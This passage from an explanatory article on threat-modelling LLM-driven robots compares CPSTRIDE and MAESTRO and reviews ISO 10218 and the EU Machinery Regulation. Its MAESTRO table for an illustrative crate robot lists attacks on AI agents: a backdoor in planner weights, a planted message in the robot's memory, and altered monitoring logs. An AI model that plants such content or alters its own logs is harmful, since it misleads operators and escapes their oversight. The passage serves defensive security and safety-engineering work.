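CPSTRIDE would add the warehouse to the crate robot's diagram, with the crate as a material in motion and the aisle as a link. Swapping the crate for a similar one is spoofing, taking it from the gripper is interception, and parking a pallet in the aisle is denial of service. An ordinary data flow diagram has no element for the crate, so an analyst could easily miss the swap. CPSTRIDE is less useful for the planner because it doesn't cover whether a command matches what the operator meant, so the X2's hug would still fit none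 of its categories.

The evidence for CPSTRIDE is one exercise on a model of a water treatment plant. Elleman and colleagues gave the CPSTRIDE rules to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and refined the results over ten rounds of conversation. The final list covers 91 elements, and for 53 of them it includes threats from aerial or underwater drones, which they say ordinary STRIDE would probably miss. They did not test this by running ordinary STRIDE on the same plant, and they report no check by independent experts. Attackers use the drones in these threats, and the exercise did not analyse a robot as the system to protect. Considering six threats for each of 91 elements gives 546 combinations, so a small team would need a way to set priorities.

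### Seven layers of an AI agent

The AI researcher Ken Huang introduced MAESTRO, which organises threats by the layer of an AI system in which they arise. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a post by the security company Bishop Fox, explains that this may help because STRIDE expects each element to have a fixed role, whereas an AI agent can act as a process, a data store and a user at once.

Here are the seven layers with examples for the crate robot, again as an illustration:

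| Layer | In the crate robot | A threat to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | The planner's weights | A backdoor |
| Data operations | The robot's memory and its map | A planted message about bay 3 |
| Agent frameworks | The software that builds prompts and calls skills | A flawed library that lets an attacker run code |
| Deployment and infrastructure | The server and the onboard computer | A factory password |
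| Evaluation and observability | Logs and monitoring | Someone alters the records |
| Security and compliance, which cuts across the others | Keys, permissions and the plan check | A stolen signing key |
| Agent ecosystem | Operators, outside services and other robots | An infected neighbour |

The list is useful for a robotics team that thinks of "the AI" as a single component. It would prompt them to examine the memory and the supplier of the weights, both of which an analysis of boundary crossings can miss. It also covers honest misunderstandings. In Bishop Fox's example, an agent that books business trips buys a ticket for the wrong employee or the wrong city, and the post classifies this under the agent ecosystem. A robot that takes the wrong crate would belong in the same category.

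However, MAESTRO has no layer for motors, loads or people nearby, so a robot maker would have to add one. The case for MAESTRO also relies more on explanation than on testing. In its post, Bishop Fox works through the example of an imaginary travel agent and does not count the threats each method finds. It recommends using both, with STRIDE for the whole system and MAESTRO for a closer look at the AI. If an AI component only fetches records within an existing workflow, Bishop Fox considers STRIDE sufficient.

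### What standards and the law require

A manufacturer cannot choose freely among these methods, because standards and law require a risk assessment. Industrial firms usually follow ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, but *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) calls its procedures too generic for problems specific to robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and in 2016 ISO/TS 15066 added requirements for those that work beside people. Many manufacturers told researchers in Gleirscher and colleagues' field that this guidance did not go far enough, and some went back to fencing off their robots.

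The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates the material on collaborative robots and adds cybersecurity requirements for attacks that could affect safety. It therefore covers a forged movement command but not a leaked customer list. The standard was written for industrial robots, so it is less useful to the maker of a household robot dog. The Robot Report describes a study that calls for stricter, independent safety certification of robots run by language models, like that in aviation or medicine.

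In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces an older directive and, as published, applies from 20 January 2027. Amendments can change its dates and duties, so a maker needs the consolidated text in force when the robot goes on sale. The Regulation requires that the software and data a machine's safety depends on be protected against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also keep evidence of interventions in that software, and its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Unprotected firmware like the Go2's would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

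Further rules apply to control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. It is debatable whether the rules cover a planner whose weights stay fixed after sale. The crate robot does not retrain itself, but its stored memories can change what it does, and its supplier can replace the model. Whether or not the rules apply, a maker has a better case if it puts the limits on task and space in the controller, where neither a memory nor a new model can alter them.
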